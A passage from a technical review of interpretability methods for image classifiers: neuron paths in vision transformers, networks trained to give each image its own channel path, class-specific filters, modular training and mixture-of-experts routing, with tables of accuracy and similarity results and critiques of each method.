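Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a single chain of neurons in the fully connected blocks for each image. They start in the first layer and repeatedly add the neuron that most increases a joint score for all the neurons chosen so far. For ViT-B/16, the chain contains 12 of 36,864 neurons.

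They tested each chain by setting its neurons to zero and by doubling them. They compared it with a chain of the most active neuron in each layer and a chain found with Lu and colleagues' formula. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network and change | Most active neurons | Lu and colleagues' formula | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, neurons removed | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
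| ViT-B/16, neurons doubled | −0.33 | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| MAE-B/16, neurons removed | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |
| MAE-B/16, neurons doubled | −1.00 | +4.15 | +7.28 |

MAE-B/16 has the same structure but different pre-training. A loss of 26.5 points from removing 12 neurons is large, and high activation is again a poor guide to a neuron's importance. But the joint score uses the probability of the image's true label, which the other two methods, as the paper describes them, don't use. Doubling neurons that raise that probability should improve accuracy, so the gains in the table come partly from knowing the answer in advance.

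The score also differs from a chain's contribution. It uses the derivative of the output with respect to each chosen neuron, not the derivative of each chosen neuron with respect to the previous one, so neighbours on the chain may be barely connected. The printed formula also multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the derivatives. If two neurons have activations of 1 and 10 and constant derivatives of 5 and 0, their joint contribution is 5, but the formula gives 11 × 5 = 55. A very active neuron with no effect on the output could therefore enter the chain.

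For each class, Wang and colleagues then counted how often each neuron appeared on the chains of its 50 images. Some neurons recurred within a class, and classes with similar meanings had similar counts. They also kept only the five most frequent neurons per layer for a class, set the other neurons in these blocks to zero and classified ten new images of that class. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they chose the neurons by activation, so using the chains added little. Like Xie and colleagues' test of merged paths, this test is limited because it uses only images of the class itself.

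### What positive-only paths leave out

Most of the methods described so far would miss a neuron like number 13 on images of a 3. Effective paths, relevance paths and CODEC keep only positive contributions. NeuronMCT can select a strongly inhibitory neuron, but it ranks neurons by their net effect, so a neuron whose positive and negative effects cancel would rank near the bottom.

Leaving out inhibition may not matter much for reproducing a prediction. In the toy network with a1 = 5 and a2 = 2, the backward rule with θ = 0.9 keeps every synapse except the negative one from a2 to d. The remaining network gives 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 4. If this were the score of the predicted class, the class would win by a larger margin, as long as the rival scores didn't also rise. A path without inhibition can therefore pass a test of whether it preserves the prediction, even though it misrepresents how the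 network computed the score.

The omission matters more for class paths. Neuron 13 lowers the score for "3" on other digits, which presumably helps the network avoid mistaking them for a 3. A path built from images of a 3 would leave this neuron out, and testing the path on images of a 3 would not reveal the loss. Similar omissions could partly explain why Yu and colleagues' one-class networks wrongly accepted some images from other classes. Their ranking used activations on the class's own images, so a filter that responds to dogs and lowers the score for "cat" would rank low for cats. One could test this by adding the filters that most reduce the "cat" score on images of other animals and checking whether the network wrongly accepts fewer images.

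Critical-path methods could also report separate totals for each unit's positive and negative parts instead of the net. Splitting a neuron's contribution by its outgoing synapses reveals some of the cancellation without a search for the strongest chains. In the digit network, this would reveal about a third as much cancellation as the chains do, but that would be enough to separate many of the balanced neurons from those that hardly affect the score.

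## Networks trained to give each image its own path

Most methods described so far take a finished network, in which every channel runs for every image, and search it for the part that matters. The path they find depends partly on how the search is done. Researchers can instead train a network to switch off different channels for different images. The path is then the list of channels that ran, which does not depend on an extraction threshold or starting value.

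*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the large family of networks that skip layers or channels depending on the image. Many are designed to save computation. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) also wanted the choice of channels to carry information about the image.

### A switch for every filter

Li and colleagues add a small module to each convolutional layer except the first and last. The module averages each channel of the layer's input into one number, then passes these numbers through two small fully connected layers to produce a score for each filter. A filter runs only if its score is above zero. The scores depend only on the layer's input, so the network can skip a filter without computing it.

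An on-off switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the score usually doesn't flip it. So during training, Li and colleagues add random noise to the scores and use the hard switch (0 or 1) for half of the images and a soft value between 0 and 1 for the other half. The gradient always comes from the soft value. If the noisy score is 0.3, for example, the hard switch is 1 and the soft value is about 0.59.

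They start from the weights of an ordinary trained network and continue training with the classification loss and three added terms:

- The label term. In each layer, a linear classifier predicts the image's class from the list of switches alone, and its cross-entropy is the loss.
- The matching term. This pulls the filters' average activations towards the pattern of the switches, so a filter that is off for an image should also respond weakly to it.
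- The sparsity term. This is the difference between the number of open switches and a target. If the target is half of a layer's 512 filters, the term is zero when 256 are open.

The label term is meant to raise the mutual information between the switches and the class, which is how much the switches reduce uncertainty about the class. Li and colleagues show that this mutual information is at least the initial uncertainty minus the classifier's cross-entropy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the initial uncertainty is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the cross-entropy were 0.3, a layer's switches would carry at least 2.0 nats of information about the class. Because the training directly rewards class-specific paths, finding them afterwards mainly confirms that the training worked.

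### What the label term adds

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the terms. The original network has an accuracy of 93.17% and needs 125 million arithmetic operations per image.

| Added terms | Accuracy | Operations (millions) | Filters on for some images | Filters never on | Filters always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.17% | 118 | 0.30% | 13.25% | 86.45% |
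| Sparsity | 92.94% | 63 | 0.24% | 59.60% | 40.16% |
| Sparsity, matching | 92.81% | 117 | 0.00% | 15.22% | 84.78% |
| Sparsity, label | 92.99% | 67 | 29.00% | 32.55% | 38.45% |
| All three | 93.08% | 63 | 30.27% | 35.24% | 34.49% |

Without the label term, almost no filter's switch depends on the image. The sparsity term alone encourages the network to choose filters image by image, but the network switches off the same 60% for every image. This version uses as little computation as the one with all three terms and is only 0.14 percentage points less accurate, a difference of 14 of the 10,000 test images. On this network, giving each image its own path saves no more computation than removing the same filters for every image.

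Even with all three terms, the paths overlap heavily. Any two paths share the 34.49% of filters that are on for every image, and together they include at most the 64.76% that are on for at least one image. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore at least 0.53, even when the images belong to different classes.

The cost in accuracy is small on most networks:

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Decoupled accuracy | Reduction in operations |
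|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 70.43% | 69.72% | 3.0 times |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.98% | 73.84% | 2.1 times |
| GoogleNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.11% | 94.65% | 3.9 times |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 71.51% | 3.2 times |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.62% | 2.0 times |

ResNet-18 loses more than two points, probably because it has less spare capacity than VGG-16. Running time also falls less than the number of operations. VGG-16 runs 2.44 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

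### Following the paths through VGG-16

In the decoupled VGG-16, the share of filters that are on for only some images grows with depth. In the last convolutional layer, 60 of the 512 filters are on for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a set of eight classes that Li and colleagues examined, the paths for animals and manufactured objects begin to separate only at the seventh convolutional layer, and those for breeds of dog at the ninth. The early layers share their filters even though the label term, which applies in every layer that has switches, pushes them to differ.

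Some switches seem to follow parts of objects. When Li and colleagues put black blocks over the wheels in photographs of a car, a bicycle and a motorcycle, filter 410 in the twelfth layer switched off in all three. So a filter can be on the paths of several classes because they share a part. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the photographs would show whether the filter depends on the wheels in particular.

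Li and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs until ResNet-56 classified them as trucks. When plotted, the paths of these images differed from those of both ordinary dogs and ordinary trucks. The researchers conclude that the altered images don't completely deceive the network. But each plotted path combines the switches of all layers, so a path that matched the dogs' in the middle layers and the trucks' in the last ones would also differ from both. Wang and colleagues had already found such a gradual change from one class to the other with their gates. Comparing the paths layer by layer would distinguish this from a path that is unusual throughout.

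Li and colleagues trained three standard classifiers to distinguish the paths of real images from those of adversarial ones. The table lists the AUROC for Wang and colleagues' gates, then for the decoupled paths.

| Classifier | 1 training image per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.879; 0.903 | 0.894; 0.941 | 0.904; 0.953 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887; 0.909 | 0.905; 0.931 | 0.910; 0.940 |
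| Gradient boosting | 0.905; 0.927 | 0.919; 0.921 | 0.915; 0.928 |

The decoupled paths are better in all nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.049. They also take much less computation, because the network produces the path while classifying the image, whereas the gates take 30 gradient steps. However, Li and colleagues don't name the network or the attack in this test. The figures for the gates cover exactly the range that Wang and colleagues reported for VGG-16, so they were probably copied from there. If so, the two detectors were tested on adversarial images made for different networks, and part of the gap may come from the images.

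### Filters that belong to a class

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, change only the last convolutional layer. They learn a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of class and filter. In some epochs (one in three on CIFAR-10), the network multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the image's true class. If a filter's gate is 0 for every class except "truck", its output becomes 0 for photographs of dogs, and the network has to recognise dogs without it. The network trains normally in the other epochs, and Liang and colleagues remove the gates after training.

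Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, and training penalizes the gates when they add up to more than a set limit. On CIFAR-10, the sum fell to the minimum, so nearly every filter had a single class. On ImageNet, a filter's gates added up to about 1.6 on average.

The table of gates describes what the training imposed, so Liang and colleagues also measured how the filters respond. For each filter, they computed the mutual information between its average activation and membership of each class, kept the highest value, and averaged over the filters. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.160 with the gates and 0.112 with ordinary training. The highest possible score is 0.325, the entropy of membership in a class that makes up a tenth of the images. The score therefore rose from about a third of the maximum to about half, a real increase that still leaves the filters far from perfectly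 class-specific.

On ImageNet, the score for ResNet-18 rose from 0.551 to 0.626. These values can't be on the same scale, because a class that makes up a thousandth of the images has an uncertainty of about 0.008. Liang and colleagues must have sampled or computed something differently for ImageNet, so only the direction of the change is informative.

Accuracy rose from 91.69% to 91.92% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 69.76% to 67.84% on ImageNet. They describe the accuracy as comparable or slightly better, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. The fall on ImageNet is consistent with the lower accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos found when they rewarded selectivity.

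An ablation supports the claim that the filters became more necessary for their classes. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with a gate above 0.5 for "plane", the network stopped recognising planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after losing the tenth of its filters most active on them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the filters were selected by gate value in one network and by activation in the other.

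Liang and colleagues also tested whether class-specific filters make attacks easier to detect. With 2,000 training images per class, a random forest's error fell from 4.15% to 3.84% for FGSM, from 4.08% to 3.25% for PGD and from 6.46% to 5.87% for Carlini-Wagner. Because these are error rates, they aren't comparable with the AUROC figures for the decoupled paths.

Other designs fix in advance which channels are assigned to which class. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) describes networks that divide a layer's channels evenly into one group per class, so that each layer can classify the image from the groups' responses.

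### Pulling the paths of a class together

In *Modularizing while Training* (2023), Qi, Sun and colleagues wanted to split a classifier into reusable modules, one per class. Like Li and colleagues, they add small layers that compute a mask over the filters for each image. But their loss compares the masks of different images. One term rewards similar masks for images of the same class, and another rewards masks that share no filters for images of different classes. A class's module contains the filters that more than 90% of its images use.

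On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, the modules keep 17.28% of the filters and have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.175. Accuracy falls from 92.29% to 90.86%. Qi and colleagues also compared their method with CNNSplitter, which cuts modules out of a network after ordinary training. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the similarity is 0.578 for CNNSplitter's modules and 0.222 for those from Qi and colleagues' method.

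Much of that difference comes from module size, however. CNNSplitter's modules keep 56.76% of the filters, while the specially trained ones keep 14.58%. Random sets of filters of these sizes would have similarities of about 0.40 and 0.08, so the observed similarities exceed chance by 0.18 and 0.14. The special training makes the modules much smaller but only slightly more distinct relative to chance.

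*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which uses similar loss terms, reports that classes still share most neurons in the early layers, while class-specific neurons appear in deeper layers.

### Routes without a class term

Recent vision models often use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each image to a few of several parallel subnetworks, the experts. These models can be used to test whether an image's route depends on its class when no loss term on the router uses class labels.

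Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) put eight experts on top of a shared ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10 in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, a student project at Uppsala University. Most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts handled many. Accuracy was 88.16% when the router chose two experts per image and 87.86% for an ordinary network of the same size. The loss included a term that spreads images evenly over the experts, and dividing them by class is an easy way to satisfy it because CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size. The router also receives the output of the whole convolutional network, where the classes are already largely separate, so these routes show little about the layers below.

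In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional networks without labels to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as a pair. They placed the router after the third of five blocks. With 4, 8 or 16 experts, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, which is much coarser than a division into classes. The animate–inanimate division reappeared in networks trained from ten random seeds.

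They also found that a route can be misleading. One expert seemed selective for deer when they tested it on photographs from ten classes, but on a broader collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy textures. Properties that people had used to judge the objects' similarity explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded. Critical paths can mislead in the same way, as with the "dumbbell" filter that responds to people's arms.

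### How mixed ordinary networks are

Ordinary networks may have class-specific paths even without a special training term. Only 0.30% of switches varied in Li and colleagues' network without the label term, but a filter that is always on can still contribute a great deal to one class's score and almost nothing to another's.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured such contributions in ordinary ResNets trained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has eight blocks with skip connections, and they ran each image through the network with all 256 on/off combinations of these blocks. From the outputs, they computed how much each combination adds beyond the effects of the smaller combinations within it. Suppose a class score is 1 with two blocks off, 3 with only the first on, 2 with only the second on and 7 with both on. The first block alone adds 2, the second alone adds 1, and their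 interaction adds 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3.

Images of the same class shared more of their strongest interactions than images of different classes did, and the difference almost vanished when Yan and colleagues shuffled the labels. Ordinary networks therefore have some class-specific structure, but it is small. When they ranked the interactions by their effect on all 1,000 class scores, the gap in Jaccard similarity between same-class and different-class images was at most 0.036 in ResNet-18 and 0.032 in ResNet-34. An image's strongest 13% of interactions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.87 to 0.89 with the strongest 13% for the whole dataset, compared with about 0.07 by chance.

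The gap was larger, up to 0.125 in ResNet-18, when Yan and colleagues ranked the interactions by effect on the predicted class's score alone. Part of that increase probably comes from the measurement, since it scores images with different predictions on different outputs. The large common core doesn't rule out class-specific channels, because the units are whole blocks with dozens or hundreds of channels each, and two classes could use different channels in the same blocks.

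Classes also differ in how distinctive their routes are. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) extracts experts from trained vision networks. Visually similar classes took similar routes. The distribution over experts for truck-like classes closely matched the distribution for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the distribution for sharks did not.

Some mixing occurs within single channels. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a channel in an ordinary ResNet-50 that responds to features of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. After training, they split it into two channels that each respond to only one of these, so at least some mixed channels can be separated without adding a term to the training loss.

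Removing weights alone seems less effective. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights more modular but doesn't simplify its computation. In language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found circuits about 16 times smaller in models trained with sparse weights than in ordinary models of similar quality. Neither result concerns image classes. One could measure what the label term changes by extracting relevance paths from the same classifier before and after decoupling, and comparing their similarity within and between classes with that of random paths of the same size.
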